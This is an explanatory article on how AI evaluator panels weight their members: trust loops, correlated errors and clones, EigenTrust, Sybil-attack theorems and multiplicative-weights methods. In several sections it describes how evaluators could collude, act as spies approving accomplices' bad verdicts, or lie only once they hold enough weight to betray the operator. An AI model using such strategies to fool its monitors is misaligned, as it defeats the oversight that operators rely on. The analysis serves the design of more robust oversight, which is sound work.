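# Weighting AI evaluators by their track records, and the risk of collusion and self-reinforcing trust

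## How AI evaluators earn weight, and how a trust loop forms

An AI evaluator is a model or program that grades, ranks or flags the work of an AI system. Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use large language models (LLMs) to mark answers, pick the better of two drafts or watch other models for misbehaviour. Oversight schemes often assign a panel of several evaluators to the same job and combine their verdicts using a voting rule. Many voting rules give some members more influence than others, usually because those members have a better track record. An evaluator's weight is its share of the influence on the combined verdict.

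The weights then depend heavily on what counts as a good record. Scoring is simple if someone has established the right answers independently of the panel. Often nobody has, so the scheme scores an evaluator by how often it agrees with the panel's combined verdict (the consensus) or by how the other evaluators rate it. Either measure can become circular. An evaluator gains weight by siding with a verdict that its own weight helped decide, and the extra weight makes the same side more likely to win next time. This cycle is a trust loop, and agreement within the panel can look excellent throughout it.

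### Why use a panel, and why count its votes unequally

A single AI evaluator has biases, including one toward its own work. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, then the usual choice of evaluator, with a panel of three smaller models from three developers. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters had ranked it fourth. On one set of factual questions, the panel's marks also matched human marks better, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.763 against 0.627, and the panel cost seven to eight times less to run. These results slightly overstate the panel's advantage, because GPT-4's kappa rose to 0.725 once the researchers told it not to overthink, and on another set of questions one of the three small models alone did better than the panel.

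Evaluators also favour other models from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 pairwise judgments from four model families and corrected for candidate quality. Each family still favoured its own members by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and the make-up of the panel changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. A panel's variety seems to matter more than its size. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that two evaluators already reduce bias and that going beyond three adds little.

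Members of a varied panel differ in skill, which is a reason to weight them unequally. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, drew panels of five from a pool of ten models and compared a plain average of their ratings with a weighted one. With weights learned from only 50 news summaries, the weighted score correlated with human ratings at 0.545 and the plain average at 0.518. Ahn's analysis shows that this modest gain would be zero if all members were equally reliable and would grow as they differed more. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), which had 18 evaluators compare 45 models, found that weighting helped most when evaluators or comparisons were few. Weights can also change from item to item. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), separate models predict how reliable each evaluator will be on a given text, and only the few most promising evaluators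 are used.

### Weights for evaluators of known accuracy

For yes-or-no questions the best weights have an exact formula, which Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published in 1982. If an evaluator is right with probability p, its weight should be

log(p / (1 − p)),

the logarithm of its odds of being right. The panel adds up the weights behind "yes" and the weights behind "no" and takes the larger total. With natural logarithms, an evaluator that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one at 70% gets 0.85 and one at 60% gets 0.41. A coin-tosser gets zero. An evaluator that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so that its "yes" counts towards "no".

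The weights use logarithms because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and logarithms turn that multiplication into addition. A vote from the 90% evaluator multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 9, while a vote from a 60% evaluator multiplies them by only 1.5. Two dissenting evaluators at 70% cannot overrule the 90% evaluator, because their combined weight (0.85 + 0.85) is less than 2.20. Overruling it takes three evaluators at 70% or six at 60%.

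In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) explain that the formula requires the evaluators' errors to be independent, "yes" and "no" to be equally likely beforehand, and p to be the true accuracy. They regard only independence as a serious restriction, since a lopsided mix of answers is easy to detect from data. In practice, though, an operator has to estimate p from a record of k right answers out of m, and a perfect record produces an infinite weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a gentler rule, which sets the weight to the estimated accuracy minus one half.

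### Where the accuracy figure comes from

The most direct source of a track record is checked outcomes, meaning correct answers that someone has established without the panel's help. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) recommends holding back a small set of items of known quality, reporting how well each evaluator separates the good items from the bad, and distrusting the ratings of any evaluator that separates them poorly. A hundred checked questions are enough to distinguish an evaluator that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time, since the gap is about three times the standard error. The questions must resemble the real work, and their answers may be hard to obtain. For example, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, trained software to find tumours on medical scans, where the checked outcome comes from a biopsy.

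Weighting evaluators by their agreement with the consensus requires no extra data. The reasoning is sound up to a point. Competent evaluators tend to agree because they get the answer right, while incompetent ones make different mistakes, so an evaluator that agrees with the rest is probably competent. Ahn found that weighting evaluators by agreement beat the plain average on all three test sets, though trusting only the evaluator that agreed most with the others was worse than averaging on two of them. The weakness is that "two wrongs make a right", as Passonneau and Carpenter put it in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*. Evaluators that make the same mistake also agree, and two that give the same wrong answer every time agree perfectly.

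A scheme can also weight evaluators by the ratings they give each other. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys systems in which models grade other models' verdicts, and lists shared biases among the unsolved problems. A model can also gain weight as an evaluator when its peers approve of its answers rather than its evaluations. In the training scheme of *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), two models compete, the remaining models score both answers from 1 to 10, and each score counts in proportion to the scorer's reputation. The model with the higher score gains reputation, so it then has more influence over which models gain reputation next. Peer approval is often just a measure of agreement. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) studies the log-odds rule with weights set by peers, and has each peer estimate an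 expert's competence from how often it expects to agree with that expert.

In *The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026), twelve language models write analogies and grade one another's without an answer key. A model's competence as a judge of facts is the rating it gets from the other models, with each rating weighted by the rater's own competence, much as EigenTrust passes trust between peers in file-sharing networks. The models' total scores correlate at 0.98 with their results on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of expert-written questions with an answer key. This is evidence that peer grading can track ability, but the correlation is for the total score, which also covers how well each model writes, and the strongest writers among these models were middling judges.

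Nordfors confines the method to factual questions because on matters of taste it would "launder conformity into competence". Four of the five seats on the council that issues the official ratings went to Anthropic's Claude models. Even on factual questions, the ratings alone can't show whether these models are the best judges or agree with each other because they are closely related.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

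The classic way to get accuracy out of agreement comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted the error rates of people compiling patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. The difficulty is a chicken-and-egg one. With the right answers one could score the observers, and with the observers' error rates one could work out the right answers. The method starts from a guess and goes back and forth:

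1. Guess the answer to every question, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as an answer key, and count how often each evaluator says "yes" when the key is "yes" and "no" when the key is "no".
3. Work out the answers again, this time giving each vote the force that those error rates justify. The result is a probability for each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

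Keeping separate error rates for "yes" and "no" lets the method use an evaluator that is merely lenient or strict. If the two rates are equal, the weights in step 3 reduce to the log-odds weights above. The method can also overrule a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2, but the estimated probability of category 1 is only 11% because that category is rare and the third annotator is the most accurate.

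The procedure assumes conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one evaluator's vote gives no further information about another's. Evaluators may agree because they are right, but their mistakes must not be correlated. Raykar and colleagues use this assumption and admit in a footnote that it is "not true in general", since nearly every radiologist spots an advanced cancer. The most relevant failure they describe is a panel with one expert and a majority of novices who all give the same wrong label, in which case a majority vote picks the novices' label. Their algorithm takes the majority vote as its first answer key, but it lets an operator bring in outside knowledge by declaring prior trust in a particular expert.

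The independence assumption is even harder to justify for panels of language models. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points to their shared prompts and failure modes, and models the dependence explicitly. The original method also needs plenty of data. In Ahn's tests, it did slightly worse than a plain average on 50 items and slightly better on the full sets. Ahn's alternative needs fewer items but still assumes independence, so, as Ahn concedes, it inherits any bias that all the evaluators share.

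### Seven evaluators, four of them clones

To see how shared mistakes affect a panel, first consider three evaluators whose errors are independent. They answer yes-or-no questions for which both answers are equally common, and each evaluator is right 80% of the time. The majority is right when all three are right (0.8³, or 51.2% of questions) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%). Together, these cases make the majority right 89.6% of the time, more often than any one evaluator.

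If four evaluators that are each right 60% of the time join the panel and always give the same answer as each other, they are effectively clones. Assume their shared errors are independent of the other three evaluators' errors. Four out of seven is a majority, so the clones decide every verdict regardless of how the three better evaluators answer, and the panel's accuracy falls to 60%. Low skill explains little of this drop, because four evaluators at 60% with independent errors would have left the panel at 86.1%.

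If the operator has no answer key and scores everyone by agreement with the consensus, the clones score 100%. A better evaluator matches the clones when both are right (0.8 × 0.6 = 48%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.4 = 8%), so it scores 56%, barely above chance. Dismissing the lowest scorers would remove the three best evaluators on the panel. Converting the scores into log-odds weights would give the clones infinite weight, so the operator would have to set a cap. With a cap at 99% accuracy, the clones' share of the total weight rises from 57% to 96%. The next round produces the same consensus and the same scores, so the clones keep their weight.

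Dawid and Skene's method fails in the same way. The majority vote gives it the clones' answers as a first key, step 2 finds that the clones never err, and step 3 confirms the key. Starting from a better guess doesn't fix this, because the false key fits the votes better than the true one. Four perfect evaluators would always vote identically, as the clones do, but under the true key their agreement on every question would have to be a coincidence. Peer approval also fails, since Nordfors's calculation gives each clone about five times the rating of a better evaluator.

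Checked outcomes put the ranking right, and yet they do not fully repair the panel.

| How the panel sets weights | Each better evaluator | Each clone | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Log-odds of agreement with the consensus, capped at 99% | 0.24 | 4.60 | 60% |
| Log-odds of accuracy on checked outcomes | 1.39 | 0.41 | 80% |
| The same, with the four clones sharing one vote | 1.39 | 0.10 | 89.6% |

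The third row shows 80%, even though each individual weight is correct, because the formula counts the clones' single opinion four times. The three better evaluators split two to one on 48% of questions, and the pair then leads by one evaluator's weight, 1.39. The four clones have a combined weight of 1.62, enough to overrule the pair. An operator therefore needs to know which evaluators duplicate each other as well as how accurate they are, but a good answer key used in the ordinary way measures only their accuracy.

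Clones can match the consensus more often than better evaluators do, even when the clones are in the minority. Suppose there are two clones instead of four, alongside the three better evaluators. The clones then match the consensus on 79.0% of questions, and the better evaluators match it on 77.0%, because the clones decide every question on which the others split.

### Collusion, correlated errors, clones and Sybil attacks

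The arithmetic is the same whatever makes four evaluators agree. For anyone trying to prevent it, the reason matters a good deal.

Evaluators collude when they act together to favour each other or a chosen verdict. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulates this by having a group of workers all give the same randomly chosen label, and contrasts them with spammers who each choose at random. The spammers' votes partly cancel because they are spread across the options, while the colluders' votes all go to one. Colluders don't have to be similar in other ways. They can vote honestly for months and coordinate only on one item that matters, so their general record gives little warning.

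Evaluators can make correlated errors without any contact, because they learned from similar data or because some items mislead nearly everyone. Passonneau and Carpenter mention human annotators who overlooked the same hard-to-identify names in a text and so seemed more reliable than they were. The extreme case is clones, which are evaluators that copy one another or behave almost identically. In a Sybil attack, one actor enters the system under many identities to gain influence. The attacker will often use clones, since running one model under four names is cheap, but using a different model for each name would still be a Sybil attack.

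A remedy for one of these can do nothing about the others. Identity checks can stop one person from taking four seats, but not four honest customers who happen to choose the same model. Requiring evaluators to commit to hidden verdicts before anyone sees the rest prevents copying, but two instances of one model will still make the same mistake.

The four clones in the example might have been an attack, but they might equally have been review tools from four vendors, all built on the same underlying model and bought by a careful buyer who wanted a second opinion. The trust loop forms even when nobody wants a wrong verdict. Researchers deliberately create milder versions of this situation when they poll one model several times and count the votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) did this with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and measured an accuracy of 0.463 with one vote,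 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. Using different models helps less than one might hope, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests. An effective vote is the contribution of one truly independent evaluator.

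## EigenTrust: passing trust from peer to peer in file-sharing networks

Designers of file-sharing networks had to deal with fake identities and colluding raters two decades before anyone put language models on panels. In a peer-to-peer network, the users' own computers (the peers) send files directly to one another, without a company in between. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) points out that nobody controls who joins. In the early 2000s, attackers mostly used decoys, answering almost any search with a file that was corrupted or did not work.

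Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed giving every peer a single trust score so that users could avoid the bad ones. They scored peers rather than files because an attacker can keep producing new fake files. The auction site eBay already had a reputation system that added up the ratings a user had received in the last six months, but it relied on central storage and counted every rater equally. EigenTrust weights each rating by the rater's own score. The same calculation is now used in evaluation schemes for AI, including EigenBench, in which language models judge one another.

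### From downloads to trust scores

Each peer starts from its own experience. If peer i has downloaded files from peer j, its local rating of j is the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones:

s_ij = sat(i, j) − unsat(i, j).

These raw ratings are easy to abuse, since a malicious peer could report a rating of a million for a friend. EigenTrust therefore sets negative ratings to zero and divides the rest by their total:

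c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_j max(s_ij, 0).

Every peer now has one unit of trust to give away, however large the numbers it reports. Suppose a peer has had eight good downloads and two bad ones from A, three good and one bad from B, and one good and four bad from C. The ratings are 6, 2 and −3, so A gets 0.75 of the peer's trust, B gets 0.25 and C gets nothing. Peers it has never downloaded from also get nothing, so the scheme does not distinguish strangers from known cheats. The shares are also relative, so a peer that has used only two mediocre uploaders gives them as much trust in total as another peer gives two excellent ones. Kamvar and colleagues accept both drawbacks because this normalisation keeps the rest of the calculation simple.

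The next step is to ask the peers one trusts whom they trust. Peer i's second-hand trust in peer k is

t_ik = Σ_j c_ij c_jk,

which weights each acquaintance's opinion by i's trust in that acquaintance. Repeating the step brings in friends of friends, then their friends, and so on. If C is the table of all the c_ij and t is the list of scores, one round of the calculation is

t ← C^T t,

where C^T is C with its rows and columns swapped. In words, a peer's new score is the sum of the trust it receives, and each contribution is larger if the giver has a high score. After enough rounds the scores stop changing, and under mild conditions they come out the same whichever peer started the process. Mathematicians call such a stable list an eigenvector, hence the name.

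The scores can also be pictured in terms of a visitor who moves from peer to peer, choosing each next stop at random, with probabilities equal to the current peer's trust shares. A peer's score is the proportion of time the visitor spends there. PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, can be pictured the same way.

EigenTrust depends on Kamvar and colleagues' explicit assumption that peers that are honest about files are also likely to be honest about their ratings. But an attacker can upload good files and still rate other peers unfairly. The assumption would be risky for language models too, even without an attacker, because the strongest writers in Nordfors's Metanym Game were only middling judges.

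The last ingredient is a trusted seed, a small set of peers that the operator has reason to trust from the outset, such as the first to join the network. A list p divides one unit of trust among the seed peers and gives zero to everyone else. The full update is

t ← (1 − a) C^T t + a p,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. In each round, a fraction a of all trust goes back to the seed, while the rest flows along the ratings. In the picture, the visitor abandons the walk with probability a at every step and restarts at a seed peer. The list p also supplies the starting scores, and a peer that has no positive ratings to report passes all its trust to the seed. In a test with 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

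### A closed ring, with and without a seed

Suppose the honest peers give 10% of their trust to a group of malicious peers, perhaps because that group sometimes uploads good files. The malicious peers give all of their trust to one another.

Without a seed, the honest peers pass 10% of their trust to the ring in every round and get none back. If they start with all the trust, they have 90% of it after one round, 81% after two and 35% after ten, and in the long run the ring has all of it.

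Now add an honest seed with a = 0.2. In each round, 80% of the trust flows along the ratings and 20% returns to the seed. If h is the honest peers' share once the scores have settled, then

h = 0.8 × 0.9 × h + 0.2, which gives h = 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71%.

With a = 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53%. The honest peers' final share depends on how much trust leaks to the ring as well as on a:

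| Share of honest peers' trust that goes to the ring | No seed | a = 0.1 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| 10% | 0% | 53% | 71% | 91% |
| 30% | 0% | 27% | 45% | 77% |

When a is 0.1 or 0.2, the ring gets a larger share of trust than the honest peers assigned it, because trust that enters the ring keeps circulating there until it returns to the seed. At a = 0.5, trust returns so quickly that the ring gets slightly less than they assigned. With a 10% leak, the ring holds 40% as much trust as the honest peers do at a = 0.2, and 90% as much at a = 0.1. A ring of a thousand peers gets no more trust than a ring of five unless the extra members attract more trust from honest peers.

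The bottom row is the worrying one for AI evaluators because honest evaluators may overrate a group that shares their mistakes or belongs to their own model family. The leak could then be far larger than 10% without any deception.

An operator could respond by raising a, but the scores would then depend less on peers' experiences with each other. The seed peers always hold at least a fraction a of all trust, so at a = 0.5 they have at least half of it, whatever the other peers have experienced. At a = 1 the scores are the operator's original list, so there is little point in collecting ratings.

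Raising a also gives limited protection against a bad seed. If one of three seed peers belongs to the ring, a third of the returning trust goes to the ring in every round. With a = 0.2 and a 10% leak, the honest share falls from 71% to 48%, and no value of a can lift it above two thirds. Kamvar and colleagues stress that no seed peer should belong to a malicious group, and they suggest using very few, such as the network's designers. A small seed is easier to vet, but each ring member in it receives a larger share of the returning trust. With one ring member among ten seed peers, the honest share would be 64% at the same settings. They leave the best way to choose the seed to later research.

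Keeping the chosen seed peers secret gives them some protection against bribery and hacking. In the basic version of the algorithm, only a seed peer itself needs to know that it is one. Seed peers in the simulations had above-average scores but rarely the highest, so an attacker could not easily identify them by score. The operator of an AI panel could use checked outcomes to choose the seed evaluators, but this would not screen out clones.

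### How the scheme held up in simulations

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on simulated networks. A typical network had 63 good peers, including three seed peers, and a varying number of malicious ones. To make the test hard, they had malicious peers connect to the ten best-connected peers to receive as many searches as possible, and had good peers upload a fake file by mistake 5% of the time. The list of settings does not give the value of a, so it is hard to tell how much of the protection came from giving the seed peers a large share.

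The first problem arose in a simulation with no attackers. There were 20 good peers and no seed, and everyone downloaded from the available peer with the highest score. One peer was soon on course to serve almost every request it could answer. This was a trust loop, in which a high score attracted downloads that raised the score further. A different peer won in each run, so the winner owed its position largely to luck.

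The remedy was to choose peers at random, with each peer's chance proportional to its score. The busiest peer then handled about 8% of downloads, and the network avoided fake files just as well. The rule also reserved 10% of downloads for peers with a score of zero, so that newcomers could prove themselves.

When malicious peers attacked separately, always uploading fakes, about 10% of all downloads were fake, mostly because of good peers' mistakes. Forming a ring gained the malicious peers almost nothing. With 40% of the network malicious, 87% of downloads were fake if users picked sources at random, compared with around 10% under EigenTrust. Kamvar and colleagues attribute this to the seed, and report that a ring greatly increases its members' scores when there is no seed. The result fits the ring arithmetic above, because peers that upload only fakes earn hardly any trust from honest peers,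 which keeps the leak close to zero.

Attackers did more damage when they earned some trust by sharing good files. In a network of 53 good and 20 malicious peers, the malicious ones did the most damage by uploading good files half the time, which raised the share of fake downloads to 28%. This strategy takes effort, because the attackers have to keep a stock of good files and help to spread them. It also tends to become less effective over time, because an attacker that uploads more fakes than good files eventually loses its positive ratings.

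In a more efficient and longer-lasting attack, some of the malicious peers acted as spies. They uploaded only good files and gave all the trust they earned to accomplices, which uploaded only fakes. About 500 good uploads led to some 5,000 fake downloads, twice as many as the disguise produced for the same effort. The spies were never detected, because peers rate one another's files but not one another's ratings. On an AI panel, a spy would be a model that gives excellent verdicts but approves its accomplices' bad ones. Checking its verdicts would not expose it, so an operator would have to check its approvals too.

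Kamvar and colleagues concede that their scheme does not address an attacker who sends a virus in one of every hundred uploads and behaves perfectly otherwise. They thought this was tolerable on networks that mainly carried music and video. It would be less tolerable for a panel that guards against rare but disastrous actions, because an evaluator might need to betray the operator only once to cause a disaster.

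A peer could lie about its own score, so EigenTrust has several other peers compute it separately and settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues say that a malicious group with over 40% of the network could corrupt this vote. Their simulations cover networks with up to 70% malicious peers, but assume that the scores are computed correctly. For groups above 40%, the simulations therefore show how well the formula works if someone trustworthy computes the scores.

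Other researchers did run reputation systems on live networks. In *Experience with an Object Reputation System for Peer-to-Peer Filesharing*, Walsh and Sirer describe running Credence on the Gnutella network. Credence collects peers' endorsements of individual files and works out which peers' endorsements to trust.

In both systems, an honest rating rests on something close to a checked outcome, because someone who downloads a fake song finds out by playing it. AI panels often lack this advantage, since an evaluator that approves another evaluator's verdict may never learn whether the verdict was right.

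### One attacker with many identities

Kamvar and colleagues discuss a Sybil attack but don't simulate it. Their attacker registers thousands of identities, each of which uploads a fake file and then disappears. New identities have no reputation to lose, and they share the 10% of downloads reserved for unknown peers. The attacker would soon take most of that share, leaving honest newcomers little chance to earn trust. Thousands of identities could also take the attacker past the 40% needed to corrupt the scores. Kamvar and colleagues propose making it harder to join, for example by setting newcomers a puzzle that computers cannot solve, but in a network of AI evaluators such a puzzle would keep out the honest ones too.

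A year before EigenTrust, *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proved how little such barriers to entry can guarantee. Its model favors the defenders, since every message arrives and nobody can jam the network. A participant sees only identities, which are names that persist from one message to the next, and wants to know that different names belong to different participants. If no central authority certifies identities, the participant can either test new ones itself or accept those that others vouch for.

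A direct test must require something one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute, but it must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. Douceur shows that an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can then pose as ρ participants, so a machine 100 times as powerful as the slowest laptop gets 100 identities. The tests must also all take place at once, because otherwise the attacker can pass under one name, free up the machine and pass again under the next, without limit.

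Vouching makes matters worse. If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, attackers who control q identities can admit as many more as they like. Unless the honest members coordinate their tests, even a single attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of q members. In a network of 1,000 honest members where 50 must vouch for a newcomer, the attacker can gain 20 identities this way.

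Douceur concludes that a large network cannot realistically meet the conditions for safety, which include nearly equal resources for everyone and simultaneous testing of all identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that researchers have kept proposing resource tests, with the more modest aim of discouraging attackers. Whether that is enough depends on how many identities an attack requires. The survey gives the example of the anonymity network Tor, where two can be enough.

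One obvious way around the theorem is to have an authority. Douceur notes that some systems rely on one without saying so. If a network identifies members by their internet addresses, it depends on the organisations that hand out addresses, and a change in their rules can undermine the network's security. EigenTrust has this weakness, since it suggests identifying a peer by its internet address and port number, and a single machine has thousands of ports. A company that runs its own AI panel is in a much better position because it knows which models it has installed, but the problem returns when strangers can register evaluators.

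### Why treating all identities alike fails

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric scoring rule can make fake identities useless in a network that cannot keep them out. A symmetric rule treats all identities alike. It scores peers only by the pattern of ratings, so if two peers swapped places in the pattern, they would also swap scores. Symmetry seems fair, and an open network with no natural leaders has good reason to want it.

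A rule is sybilproof if a peer can never use fake identities to draw level with, or overtake, someone who ranked above it. The fake identities may rate one another in any way the attacker likes. There is one uninteresting exception to the theorem, a rule that always gives everyone the same score. For any other symmetric rule, the attack works as follows:

1. Find a network in which one peer, Bob, scores higher than another, Mallory. There must be one, or the rule would always give everyone the same score.
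2. Mallory creates a fake identity for every peer in the network, including Bob and herself. She copies all the ratings too, so that if Alice trusts Bob, fake Alice trusts fake Bob by the same amount.
3. The network now consists of two identical halves. A symmetric rule has no grounds for scoring them differently, so fake Bob gets exactly the same score as Bob.
4. Fake Bob belongs to Mallory. She now has an identity that ranks level with someone who used to rank above her.

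Mallory did not need any honest peer to trust her, but she did have to copy the whole network. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric rule is safe even from attackers who add just one identity. Peers can also cheat without fake identities, by lying about whom they trust. In a parallel result, Loiseau states that under any symmetric rule where an extra endorsement never lowers a peer's rank, some peer can climb the ranking by misreporting its trust in others.

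PageRank in its standard form is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust if the operator spreads p equally over all identities instead of a chosen seed. In the ring example, an equal spread would let the ring gain trust by registering fake identities. If it registered nine for every honest peer, only a tenth of the returning trust would reach honest peers. With a = 0.2 and a 10% leak, their share would drop from 71% to 7%.

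### Measuring trust from a fixed viewpoint

Duplicating the network does not help Mallory if the rule measures trust from one particular peer. She can copy that peer too, but the calculation starts from the original, and no rating leads from the original half of the network to the copy, so fake Bob scores zero. Seeded EigenTrust works this way. It treats its seed peers differently from other peers, so the theorem does not apply to it.

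Escaping the theorem does not make a rule sybilproof. Suppose the ratings of honest peers bring Mallory one unit of trust per round, in a network so large that hardly any of the trust she gives away comes back to her. If she creates one fake identity and the two give all their trust to each other, then with a = 0.2 her score settles at 1 / (1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8 units, nearly triple what it was, without her uploading any extra files. The seed limits this gain. Further fake identities add nothing to her own score, and however many she creates, their total including hers cannot exceed 1/a, or five units, unless honest peers give them more. *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) also gives a proof that PageRank is attack-resistant when trust starts from a seed.

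Two other rules give firmer guarantees. The max-flow rule treats each rating as a pipe, wider for more trust, and scores a peer by how much could flow to it from the chosen viewpoint. Everything that reaches Mallory's identities must pass through the pipes from honest peers to her, and adding identities does not widen those pipes. Loiseau reports that under this rule no fake identity can score higher than its creator did alone. Mallory may still be able to overtake a rival. If some of the rival's trust flows through her, she can cut it off, which lowers the rival's score and leaves hers unchanged.

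PathRank, which scores a peer by its single best path of trust from the viewpoint, also prevents this. Mallory can interfere with a rival's best path only if it runs through her, and in that case the rival already does not rank above her. Loiseau lists PathRank as safe against fake identities in both score and rank. However, PathRank ignores most of the evidence, so a peer with one excellent recommendation does as well as a peer with a hundred equally good ones.

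*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) uses a version of max-flow to limit an attacker's bogus votes to roughly the number of trust links between honest users and the attacker's identities. Designs for open markets of AI agents have since included limits on the flow of trust between groups. Guarantees of this kind may still be too weak for some uses. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) sets stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman for networks in which participants do work for one another.

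Scores computed from a fixed viewpoint are also not neutral. Two peers that start from different places can rank the same evaluator differently, so anyone who publishes a single ranking must choose whose viewpoint to use. An honest newcomer that nobody near the viewpoint knows will score zero, just as fake Bob does. These rules also don't detect correlated errors. If four review tools built on the same model each earn the trust of honest customers, a flow limit allows all four votes.

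## Recommender systems that score raters against checked outcomes

EigenTrust's spies were safe because nobody checked their ratings of other peers. Recommender systems use people's ratings to suggest products, films or news stories to others, who then find out for themselves whether the suggestions were good. If raters gain weight only from these checked outcomes, members of a colluding ring gain nothing by praising one another.

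Researchers have proved strong guarantees for such schemes, some of which hold even when fake raters vastly outnumber honest ones. The guarantees limit the total damage over many items but do not rule out a disaster on a single item. This drawback is minor for a news site but serious for AI oversight.

### Hedge: cutting an evaluator's weight after each mistake

The basic tool is the Hedge algorithm of Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, which belongs to a family of methods known as multiplicative weights. It works as follows:

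1. Give all N evaluators the same weight.
2. For each new item, pick one evaluator at random, with chances proportional to the weights, and follow its verdict.
3. When the checked outcome arrives, give every evaluator a loss between 0 (right) and 1 (completely wrong).
4. Multiply each evaluator's weight by e^(−η × loss), and go back to step 2.

The number η, the learning rate, sets how harshly the algorithm punishes a mistake. The usual measure of success is regret, the gap between Hedge's expected total loss and that of the best single evaluator. Neuteboom (2020), in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment*, gives the standard result. If the operator knows the number of rounds T in advance and sets η = √(8 ln N / T), then

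regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 107 with 10 evaluators, 186 with 1,000, and 322 with a billion, so it grows slowly as identities are added. If the best of ten evaluators makes 2,000 mistakes, Hedge should make at most about 2,107.

The bound grows slowly because each mistake shrinks a bad evaluator's weight by a constant factor. Suppose one evaluator is always right and 999 are always wrong. With η set for 10,000 rounds, the good evaluator starts with a thousandth of the total weight and reaches half after 93 rounds. Hedge makes about 93 mistakes in all, compared with 54 with only nine bad evaluators.

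The bound holds for every possible sequence of losses, including one that an attacker chooses, so unlike the log-odds formula it doesn't require independent errors. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on the bound's rate of growth in the worst case. Following the evaluator with the best record so far has no such guarantee. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) points to a sequence in which two evaluators take turns being wrong, timed so that the current leader always makes the next mistake. This strategy is then wrong almost every time, although each evaluator is wrong only half the time. On easier data, following the leader can beat more sophisticated methods.

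Hedge also limits the influence of the four clones from the seven-evaluator example, if the outcomes are real. After 1,000 checked questions, a clone that is right 60% of the time typically has about 1/2,700 of the weight of an evaluator that is right 80% of the time. However, Hedge follows one evaluator at a time, so its accuracy in this example cannot exceed 80%, while a majority vote of the three better evaluators would reach 89.6%.

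An operator can recover the difference by treating every possible trio as an extra evaluator whose verdict is the trio's majority vote. The 35 trios bring the number of candidates to 42. Over 10,000 rounds, the regret bound rises from 99 to 137, but the best candidate makes about 1,040 mistakes instead of 2,000. The operator does not need to know which evaluators are clones, because it can see from the trios' records which combinations work.

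### An evaluator that lies only when it has influence

A malicious evaluator might tell the truth to build up its weight, then lie once it has enough. In *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020) analysed a panel of two evaluators. The honest one is right with probability μ, and the malicious one knows every answer. Their relative weights change only when they disagree.

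If the malicious evaluator has to fix all its answers in advance, lying every time does almost as much harm as the most harmful strategy. Its weight soon falls to near zero, which leaves the panel with the honest evaluator's error rate of 1 − μ.

Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, proved that a malicious evaluator that can adapt can keep the average loss above 1 − μ forever if the penalty for a mistake stays fixed. Suppose μ is 80% and each mistake halves an evaluator's weight before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. The malicious evaluator lies whenever it has half the total weight. Once a lie has cut its share to a third, it tells the truth until the honest evaluator makes a mistake, which brings its share back to half. This cycle raises the average loss from 20% to 22.7%, and Bayraktar and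 colleagues show that no strategy can raise it above 1 − μ², or 36%.

The attack is consistent with the regret bound, which requires a smaller η for a longer run. A more general version of the bound in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) is (ln N)/η + ηT/2, and if η is fixed, the second term grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that shrinking the penalty in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the round number, brings the long-run average back to 20%.

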